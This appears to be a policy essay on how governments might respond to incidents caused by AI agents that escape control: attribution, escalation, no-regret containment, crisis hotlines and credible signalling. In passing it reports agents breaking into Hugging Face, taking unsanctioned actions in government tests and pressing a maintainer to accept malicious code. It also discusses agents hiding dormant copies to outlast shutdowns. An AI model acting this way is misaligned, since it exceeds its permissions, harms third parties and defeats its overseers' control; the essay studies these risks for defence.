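*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes other difficulties that European officials had in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to large-scale cyberattacks that criminals had carried out with a fictional AI model, FlowGPT. The ministers' own government had backed and funded the model's developer. The players had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing when they could have been responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks because they had no good way to check it.

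An affected state facing a foreign developer would have less leverage than those ministers, who could at least have threatened to withdraw the developer's public money.

### Measures that do not need a cause

A no-regret measure is a step worth taking whatever the cause turns out to be. The Robot Insurgency players identified three: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The table adds further judgements about which steps can go ahead at once.

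| Measure | Before the cause is known? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defences of likely targets | Yes | It helps against an agent, a gang or a state |
| Isolate suspect data centres at home | Yes, if they can be reconnected quickly | It cuts off any intruder that is using them |
| Plan how to stop dangerous machines | Yes | A plan commits nobody to using it |
| Copy the logs | Yes | Investigators will need them in every case |
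| Ask a cloud company to suspend an account | Yes | The company need not admit fault |
| Offer the operator technical help | No | A hostile operator would learn what the victim knows |
| Lock down networks jointly with a rival | No | It could expose the defences to the attacker |
| Impose sanctions or bring charges | No | Someone has to be named |
| Retaliate, or move forces to pre-empt a rival | No | It could start a conflict with an innocent state |

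Measures of this kind also give leaders more time. A hospital that can work on paper for two days gives ministers two more days to find out who is in its network. In the formula above, better defences reduce *L*, the loss from holding back, because the next attack will do less damage. Leaders then need to be surer of the culprit before a strike makes sense.

The term "no-regret" is generous, though, because the players did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or whether the United States could shut down selected systems at all. They thought its current ability to do so was poor, and they wanted estimates of the economic side effects. The government would also need help from foreign manufacturers, which would have made many of the machines.

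Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much disruption they would cause. Measures in the lowest class affect no more than one data centre, and only these could be taken with little regret if the suspicion proved wrong. The middle class covers significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as cutting network connections. The highest covers emergency shutdowns of power and production, for which he would require extremely high confidence because they could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

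Officials will be more willing to disconnect a data centre if they can quickly restore it, for example by the next morning, when the alarm proves false. But Gruetzemacher warns that if the threat is still there when the restrictions end, everyone will face the same problem again. An agent could have left dormant copies on other devices, so seeing no activity the next morning does not prove that it has gone.

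Some precautions can also alarm a rival. If a country suddenly takes its military communications off the normal networks, foreign intelligence services may conclude that it is preparing for war. It would be safer to take most of these precautions before any incident. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should expect regular AI accidents and invest in withstanding them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that small failures in complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes combine in ways that no safety device can prevent. Jackson presents resilience mainly as an economic advantage, but a country that can absorb an accident also has less reason to retaliate hastily.

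### Disabling machines in another country

Even if it were legal, an operation to switch off an agent's servers abroad would probably look like an attack to the people who run them. Like a hostile intruder, the affected state's technicians would have to find a flaw or use a stolen password, gain administrator rights, and stop programs they did not install.

The hosting state would also have to trust the intruder not to do anything else. A government that can stop an agent on a foreign server can usually also copy files or leave a way back in. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states often enter foreign networks for defensive reasons, but that the owners cannot tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack.

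A runaway agent creates a further risk. The hosting state may discover the affected state's technicians while investigating damage on the same machines. It would then have evidence of a real intrusion by a specific foreign government, and might blame that government for everything the agent had done.

Such operations can also disrupt systems they were not aimed at. In 2008, the American military took down a website that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to gather intelligence on extremists. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that this accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. Saudi Arabia and Germany were friendly to the United States, and nobody mistook the disruption for war, but a rival might react more harshly if the servers belonged to its banks.

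French police used a gentler method in 2019, when they took over a server near Paris that controlled a network of infected computers called Retadup. When an infected machine contacted the server for orders, the server sent an instruction that made the malicious program delete itself. This cleaned more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America, without the police breaking into any of them. An affected state could do something similar if an agent took its orders from a machine on that state's territory. The method would not work against an agent that operates without outside instructions.

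In the second turn, Robot Insurgency players raised options ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over an area. Those that cover the widest areas need a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. A rival whose satellites detected one would probably have to decide how to respond before anyone could explain that the target was AI agents.

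### What governments did after the 2026 incidents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a US House cybersecurity subcommittee asked the company for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in October. The European Commission asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, The Next Web reported. On December 4, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

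On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 17 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in its own tests. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had allowed internet access and deliberately disabled the developers' filters against misuse. In the most serious case, an agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. At least one government body has thus been willing to publish an embarrassing account of agents it ran itself, and the Institute for Security and Technology judged the report more complete than the companies' disclosures.

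The other governments directed their questions at companies. Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI over the health portal but did not accuse Washington of sending the agent. Everyone involved was on good terms with the United States, and nobody had been hurt.

These governments also reacted after a company had named the model responsible. They did not have to choose a response while a rival was still a suspect, so their restraint is only weak evidence of how they would behave in that situation.

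### The argument that a misread incident leads to conflict

The fear that an AI accident could start a conflict rests on four steps:

1. An agent does serious harm before anyone can establish where it came from.
2. The affected state's leaders suspect a rival state.
3. They retaliate on that suspicion.
4. The rival answers in kind, and the exchange grows.

Attribution can be slow. The White House took seven months to accuse North Korea publicly over WannaCry, and OpenAI told Australia about its agent twelve weeks after the intrusion.

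It is much less clear that the harm would be serious. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategists' expectations. He attributes their largely tactical use to three characteristics, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, point to disruption in Britain's health service, winter power cuts in Ukraine, and the worldwide damage from NotPetya. These attacks were costly and frightening, but they killed few people, if any. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have killed anyone either. An agent could overwrite drug records or shut down a water plant without unusual hacking skill, so serious harm is plausible, but there is no real case of it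 yet.

### Whether leaders would suspect a rival

Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions discussed who was most likely responsible, and China was prominent in those discussions. A survey of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point also suggests that people readily look for a state behind an unexplained attack. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, asked 735 cadets about a fictional attack on American forces in Somalia. 245 of them read a version in which the attackers were insurgents with no named sponsor, and 58% of this group guessed that a state supported the insurgents. The most common guesses were Iran (44 cadets), China (29) and Russia (20).

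Some of this suspicion may come from the survey itself. The cadets had already answered questions about Iran, and the insurgents in the description crossed into Somalia from abroad.

Suspicion also depends on how well two countries already get on. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of possible responses to a cyberattack. In one pair, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible, or 40% certain that the United Kingdom was, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). Respondents were less willing to retaliate when the agencies were less certain, but they gave rivals less benefit of the doubt than they gave allies. The same evidence could therefore lead a state to open an enquiry if the agent was an ally's but make an accusation if it was a rival's.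 The argument's second step is probably sound for states that are already rivals.

### Whether they would retaliate on suspicion

Leaders have some reason to retaliate before they are certain, because a careful attacker would have little to fear if they always waited for proof. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky model this problem mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). In their model, a defender faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable signal of which one struck. If one possible attacker becomes more aggressive, it attracts more of the suspicion, so the others can attack with less fear of punishment.

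In the model, insisting on too much certainty can weaken deterrence, and so can getting better at detecting attacks whose source is hard to identify. A defender does best to decide in advance how it will respond, but that does not always mean retaliating more after every signal. These findings are hard to apply to a loss-of-control incident because punishment deters people who choose to attack. Retaliating against a government will not discourage an AI agent that the government did not send, although a state punished for its companies' accidents might supervise those companies better.

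Survey researchers mostly find that uncertainty makes people more cautious. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) gave members of the public descriptions of attacks that varied in method, damage, timing and certainty of attribution. Support for retaliation fell for both physical attacks and cyberattacks when the attack took a long time to discover or it was unclear who was responsible. Kreps and Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Hedgecock and Sukin's result suggests that one reason is that cyberattacks are more often covert.

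The cadets were also cautious about retaliating against the state they suspected. When the insurgents had no named sponsor, 72% of the cadets wanted to retaliate against the insurgents themselves and only 8% against the most likely sponsor. Leaders might not have the same choice after an AI accident. They can attack a rebel camp without attacking its sponsor, but an agent on rented servers has no camp, so the suspected state could be the only visible target.

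The effect of deaths on public support for retaliation is less clear. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed news reports of fictional attacks to about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. Hedgecock and Sukin, however, found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. These surveys measure what people say about an invented event, while a cabinet would have to consider intelligence briefings, military advice and a rival's likely reply.

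After real incidents that killed people, governments have differed in whether they used force. On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, the United States fired cruise missiles at targets that included a medicine factory in Sudan. American officials believed the factory was linked to chemical weapons, but the evidence, chiefly a soil sample, was disputed from the start. In March 2010, the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank and 46 sailors died. Investigators took about eight weeks to conclude that a North Korean torpedo was responsible, which North Korea denied. South Korea then cut trade but did not strike back. Sudan could do little to harm the United States, whereas North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul. These cases fit the CSIS researchers' expectation that a rival's strength makes leaders more careful.

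States have usually responded to cyber operations with restraint. Healey and Jervis report the optimists' argument that no state has yet answered a cyberattack with an armed attack. The nearest exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, and Israel said it had stopped the cyberattack before the bombing. After Russia's SolarWinds espionage campaign was discovered in December 2020, politicians of both American parties called for retaliation, but a survey reported in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* found the public highly sceptical. Four months later, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats.

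Mistaken certainty may be more dangerous than doubt. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) reports on a wargame with 580 players that varied what teams knew about weaknesses in nuclear command systems. Fear that their own side's systems were vulnerable gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Teams that were overconfident in their ability to hack the other side posed a greater danger, because they chose more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. A government misled by planted evidence would be similarly overconfident, because it would believe it knew the cause of the incident.

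The game had its own limits. Its 115 teams included students as well as people from government, the military and industry. Each team played two separate moves, with no opposing team and no one to decide the consequences, according to the archive record for Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*. The game is therefore better evidence about a first decision than about escalation. The argument is weakest where it assumes that a state would retaliate on suspicion alone, at least if few people have died and the suspect can hit back hard.

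### Whether the rival would answer in kind

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons why exchanges of cyberattacks seldom escalate. A government may have no suitable way into the other side's systems when it wants to respond. Even if it has one, the effects of an attack are uncertain and often limited. The attack may also reveal a flaw the government had kept secret, or cause it to lose a source of intelligence. And since most cyberattacks do limited damage, responding with conventional military force is rarely worth the risk.

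Valeriano and Maness looked for cyber conflict between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found it in only 20 of 126 pairs. But states do sometimes answer in kind. After Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, hackers working for Iran disrupted the websites of American banks for months. American officials saw this as retaliation for Stuxnet and for sanctions. The United States eventually brought criminal charges, and the exchange did not grow into a war.

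Results from the West Point survey were more mixed. Sukin and Hedgecock varied the type of attack (physical or cyber) and the attacker (the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or unattached insurgents). The casualties were always four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. A response counted as escalation if it used physical means after a cyberattack or targeted a state after an attack by insurgents.

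| Initial attack | Chose to escalate | Chose a milder response |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 40.7% | 26.1% |
| Physical attack | 5.0% | 43.0% |

About a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force, so they were less reluctant to move from cyber to physical conflict than some researchers had expected. However, their responses to deniable attacks were usually milder in absolute terms. After an attack by Iran's own army, 27% of cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran. After an attack by insurgents that Iran sponsored, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets who read about that attack thought Iran's ties to the insurgents were strong.

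The study's design accounts for part of the difference in the table. All the cadets chose from the same list of responses, but more of those responses counted as escalation after a cyberattack than after an attack by an army. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of answers were escalatory, compared with 43% expected from random choice. After a physical attack by the same group, 9% were escalatory, compared with an expected 29%. The evidence that cadets avoided escalation after a physical attack is therefore clearer than the evidence that they favored it after a cyberattack.

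Most of this research is about states that were attacked by the country they blame. Iran knew it had struck the banks, so American charges cannot have surprised it. A rival wrongly blamed for an AI accident would know it had done nothing, so it would probably see retaliation as the start of a conflict and feel a stronger need to respond than a guilty state would. Neither the surveys nor the counts of past operations test this directly.

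### How good a guide past cyber operations are

People who worry about escalation can reply that the reassuring record comes from operations that killed few people and that the people running them could stop. The spies behind the SolarWinds campaign, for example, could have ended it by logging off. A runaway agent might do more harm and keep going regardless of what any government decided.

WannaCry and NotPetya are a partial answer to this objection, because both spread further than anyone could easily control and neither led to an armed response. A British researcher halted much of WannaCry on its first day by registering a web address he found in its code, without knowing that this would stop it. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and caused billions of dollars in damage. But both programs followed fixed instructions, and defenders could learn in days what they would do, whereas an AI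 agent can try another route when someone blocks the first.

AI may also weaken some of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons for restraint. AI tools now find software flaws faster, so a government that wanted to retaliate quickly would more often have a way into its target's systems. Healey and Jervis argue that cyber operations can let rivals compete without fighting in quiet times, but that the same operations may provoke a war in an acute crisis. An AI accident would be most dangerous during such a crisis, when neither side had time to investigate.

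The four steps are also linked, so multiplying separate odds for each would be a mistake. A high death toll would make leaders angrier and more afraid of another attack, and a crisis already under way with a rival would make them more likely to suspect that rival and the rival more likely to hit back.

An agent that keeps attacking after a government retaliates could create a further misunderstanding. Suppose a government blames a rival for an agent that has shut down several hospitals. It disables part of the rival's power grid and demands that the attacks stop. The next day the agent hits two more hospitals. In an ordinary conflict, that would mean the rival had refused, and leaders would feel pressure to strike harder. Here the rival cannot comply, because it does not control the agent and may not know where it is. The rival's best answer might be to show that the same agent had attacked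 hospitals in its country too, but someone in the accusing government would have to be willing to look at the logs.

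## Channels for talking between governments during an incident

The wrongly blamed rival in that example would need a line that somebody answers so that it could show its logs to the accuser. An incident channel is an agreed line that governments use to inform or question each other about a dangerous event. It can be a link between presidents or an email address for engineers, and each kind suits different messages.

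| Channel | Who is at each end | What it is good for | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | Presidents or prime ministers, through operators | Decisions nobody else can make, such as holding back forces | Leaders rarely know the technical details, and may refuse to talk |
| Staffed notification centre | Duty officers, day and night | Written notices in an agreed form | The officers pass messages on and cannot answer hard questions |
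| Technical contact point | Computer-security staff | Addresses to block and passwords to cancel | The staff cannot speak for their government about its intentions |
| Unofficial contact | Academics, former officials, company engineers | Trying out ideas, and keeping in touch when governments are not speaking | Nobody involved can commit a government |

An affected state will often need more than one of these channels. In July 2026, engineers at two companies traced the Hugging Face intrusion by comparing their findings, but they could not have assured a foreign ministry that no spy agency was involved.

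### Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated, so leaders had an exact text and time to consider it. Operators tested the line every hour.

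The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* and killed 34 people. The US Navy launched aircraft towards the ship. Soviet officers watching the American fleet could have thought the United States was joining the war. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Israel had apparently hit the ship in error and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. The message was easy to believe because the Soviets could see where the aircraft went.

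Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to Syria. The link made both messages faster and clearer, but only the first eased tensions.

In September 1971 the two governments agreed on when they had to call each other. The rules cover four situations:

- If an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might set off a nuclear weapon and could lead to war, each side must notify the other immediately. The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless.
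- If a side's warning systems detect unidentified objects, or something interferes with those systems, it must notify the other immediately when this could lead to war.
- Each side must announce in advance any missile test that goes beyond its own territory in the other's direction.
- In any other unexplained nuclear incident, each side must act so as to avoid being misunderstood, and may ask the other for information.

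In 1985 they clarified that they would also consult about incidents involving terrorists or other unauthorised groups.

Neither government has to know the cause before it calls. The rule on interference is also unusual because it requires the victim to call the most obvious suspect. This would make sense in an AI incident, since an innocent suspect could search its own laboratories while there was still time. In an unofficial dialogue, American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent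 nuclear crisis*.

The 1971 duty was easier to carry out than an AI version would be. A government owns its nuclear weapons and keeps count of them, but most AI agents belong to companies, which may not know where their agents are.

### Centres with someone on duty

In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices staffed around the clock. The officers exchange standard notices, such as those about missile launches and movements of weapons, and do not negotiate. Under New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation.

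Russia continued to announce missile launches under a separate agreement from 1988. On November 21, 2024, it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed that Russia had notified the United States shortly before the launch through nuclear risk reduction channels, and the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia sent the warning 30 minutes ahead. Without it, American officers would have had to work out for themselves what the missile was and where it was going, during a war in which the United States was arming Ukraine.

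A notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but nobody told the Russian radar crews. When the rocket launched on January 25, 1995, they thought it looked like a missile from an American submarine, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. In an AI incident, the people who need the notice may work for a hospital or a power company, so the duty officer needs their telephone numbers too.

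### Cyber links

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin adapted these arrangements for computer networks. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software, and officials could send formal questions about incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

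On October 31, 2016, a week before the presidential election, the Obama administration sent Russia a message through the centres about its interference. The administration had already publicly accused Russia of hacking and leaking emails. Russia's reply was noncommittal, according to the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, and stolen emails kept appearing until the election. It is hard to tell whether the message helped. The administration mainly feared that Russia would tamper with voting, and no one has shown that Russia changed any votes, but it may never have planned to. The channel was meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the American government believed it already understood what Russia was doing.

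Most countries have no such line to a nuclear power. Since May 2024 they have been able to use a United Nations directory, in which each state can list a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents. More than 100 states have joined, and UN staff regularly send test messages to check that the contacts answer. The directory would have given an Austrian or Australian official a contact in Washington, but the official would have needed to know which country to call. The contacts are also not required to provide useful information.

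### Calls that China did not take

On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island. Although a direct line between the two presidents had existed for three years, Chinese officials did not take American calls for hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the American ambassador delivered a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" twice, once for the pilot's death and once for landing without clearance, but did not accept blame for the collision.

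On February 4, 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two governments were still in touch through their diplomats. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had spoken by telephone on February 3 with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat.

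The equipment worked in both cases. One likely reason for the silence is that Chinese officials will not speak in a crisis until their leaders have settled on a position. Beijing also withholds military contact in protest, and had suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A line for AI incidents could fail for the same reasons. A duty officer who could acknowledge messages and pass them on without approval would at least get the facts to Beijing while the leaders decided what to say.

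### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington. The White House published its account late on September 25, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list of results.

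| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Talks about risks and benefits | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The incident line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

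Each government described the channel in one sentence. Most of the differences are small, but the name of the technology could matter. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses only "AI". If "super intelligence" is just a new name for AI, both texts cover the same events. But the term usually means AI far more intelligent than people, so an American official who did not want to report an embarrassing incident could argue that a mediocre agent loose in a Chinese hospital was not super intelligence.

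On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the alerts would concern each country's own models, and that Bessent gave no start date. That wording would leave a gap in a case like Kimi K3, in which an American firm tested a Chinese model. Washington could decline to send an alert because the model was Chinese, and Beijing could say it knew nothing about the test.

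Three basic matters were still open in public on November 17, the day before the leaders of the Asia-Pacific countries gathered in Shenzhen:

- **The trigger.** Neither government had said what counts as a reportable incident.
- **The operator.** Nobody had said who would staff the line. Bessent led for the United States, but the Treasury does not investigate escaped agents.
- **The time limit.** The September statements contain none, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public about what either side must do after an alert.

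Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said the leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. The governments do not appear to have published any agreement from the meeting on the trigger, the operator or the time limit.

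Governments will find it hardest to agree on what should trigger use of a channel. In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the commentator Wang Zhiyuan asks who decides that an event is a serious threat to national security, and whether one side could set the threshold alone. He also retells a CNN report of a near miss that spring. An American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and had the operation stopped. The Pentagon declined to comment.

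Wang suggests that this led to the channel, but his only evidence is that it happened first. The case is more useful for testing when governments should use such a channel. No AI system had escaped anyone's control, so a rule limited to loss of control would not cover it. Yet if soldiers had boarded the ship, Beijing would have badly needed to hear that a chatbot's mistake was the cause and that Washington was calling off the operation.

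The Chinese and US armed forces also plan a memorandum on crisis communication. Xinhua and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) both mention it separately from the AI channel. An incident involving an AI agent in a military network could fall under either arrangement, so the duty officers on both lines would need to know about each other.

Other countries cannot use a line between Washington and Beijing. *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (吴 and 冯, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China would also keep talking to the United States. A UN version of the incident channel would suit small affected states better, but it would take longer to agree on.

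### Whether regular contact would help

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an AI crisis. Officers who exchange a routine notice every week learn what the other side means by "agent" or "contained", and find out quickly when a contact has changed jobs. A message during a crisis also looks less strange to them. If the first notice ever sent reports an agent in a weapons laboratory, its recipients may spend an hour wondering whether it is genuine.

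The United States and China have had little practice at official talks on AI. Their first took place in Geneva in May 2024, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that this channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, complained in September that more than two years had passed without another official dialogue. The countries' leaders have met more often. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said that Trump and Xi were about to have their third meeting of the year, with a fourth to come in Miami. But summits give no practice to the staff who would be on duty during an incident.

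Unofficial contact partly fills the gap in official channels. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese officials and scholars met in Beijing in August with an American group that included the Asia Society. "Track 1.5" means that officials take part without formally negotiating. Such meetings can produce a draft list of incidents worth reporting, which a government can later adopt or disown.

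Sceptics doubt that a hotline would be much use between governments that distrust each other. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident and no shared understanding of how to respond, so either could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warned that distrust could hold up cooperation, and suggested starting with technical information that is not sensitive. EconoTimes summarises both arguments. There is some evidence for Chan's worry. In late August, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster demanded proof that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks (Bloomberg, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*,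 2026), but the talks went ahead anyway.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and may lower the risk of accidental escalation. She points out that it has no enforcement or verification and does not limit what either country builds, so it is a mistake to judge it as arms control.

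The record moderately supports the view that routine contact helps governments keep talking in a crisis. Russia kept sending the United States missile notices during a war, after decades of doing so every few weeks, while China, which had no such routine with the United States, did not answer the telephone in 2001. But Russia and the United States also had a binding agreement and thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at each other, so routine may not have been the main reason the notices continued. Regularly exchanging minor notices would take little effort, but the sceptics are right that it would not make anyone believe a surprising claim.

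### Why "it was an accident" is cheap to say

An innocent government that has lost control of an AI agent will say it was an accident. So will most attackers, because the claim carries no penalty and may delay retaliation. Economists call such a message cheap talk. Suppose an official in the affected state puts the chance of an attack at 50%, and thinks an innocent government would claim an accident 95% of the time and an attacker 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing the claim should lower her estimate only to about 49%.

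Suppose the caller also lists every machine its agent has entered, including three that the victim had not found. The official thinks that 80% of innocent governments would do this, but only 10% of attackers, who would be giving up access they had worked for. Her estimate falls to about 11%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the list is persuasive because an attacker would be much less likely to provide it. Jervis made a similar distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) between signals, which a liar can send as easily as an honest person, and indices, which are hard to fake because they are tied to what the sender really is or can do.

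A claim that is easy to make can still be true. In February 2023, China said that its balloon over the United States was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. The United States insisted that it was built for spying. Later that year General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, said that high winds had probably carried it over the country and that it had collected no intelligence there. If he was right, China's account of the wind was true, but few people in Washington believed it because China also claimed the balloon was civilian. A government that wants others to believe an AI incident was an accident should therefore avoid lying about what the agent was for.

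Timing also affects how credible a claim is. OpenAI apparently told Australia about its intrusion before anyone there had noticed, which a spy who wanted to keep the access would have had no reason to do. The same claim would have been much less credible after a public accusation.

### Evidence that an attacker would rather not send

A developer state has four main ways to support its claim, and each gives away secrets.

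| What the sender offers | What the victim can check | How an attacker could still cheat | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search indicators, such as addresses, file names and accounts that the agent used | Whether the same traces are on its own machines | List only traces that the victim has already found | The agent's tools, and some of the developer's computers |
| The agent's logs | Whether the actions match its own records | Write an innocent instruction in advance, or leave out pages | The model's abilities, flaws that nobody has patched, other customers' data |
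| A shutdown at an announced time | Whether the activity stops | Stop a deliberate attack in the same way | How the developer controls its agents, and perhaps where they run |
| Access for the victim's experts | Original files, test plans, staff messages | Prepare the site and the staff | Potentially an unreleased model and the laboratory's security |

Search indicators are the best thing to send first. They help the victim whether or not it believes the sender. An attacker who hoped to stay in the victim's systems would lose a lot by sending a long list. An innocent developer gives up relatively little, although a rival's intelligence service will keep the list of addresses.

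Logs are more persuasive than they should be, because a sender's record that matches the victim's minute by minute proves only that the sender ran the agent, which an attacker could also prove. The useful records show what people intended, such as the instructions, the test plan and the messages staff sent when they discovered the problem. Records from before the incident are the most useful, since nobody had a reason to fake them yet unless they were planning an attack.

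A developer can keep its logs private for a while and still make them harder to doctor. On the first day, it sends the victim a hash, a short code computed from the files. The code would change if anyone altered a single character, but it reveals nothing useful about the contents. If the victim's experts see the files a month later, they can recompute the code to check that the files are the same. They would still have to judge whether the files were genuine on the first day. The victim can also test the developer's account by picking ten moments from its own records and asking the developer what the agent was doing at each, without disclosing what it saw.

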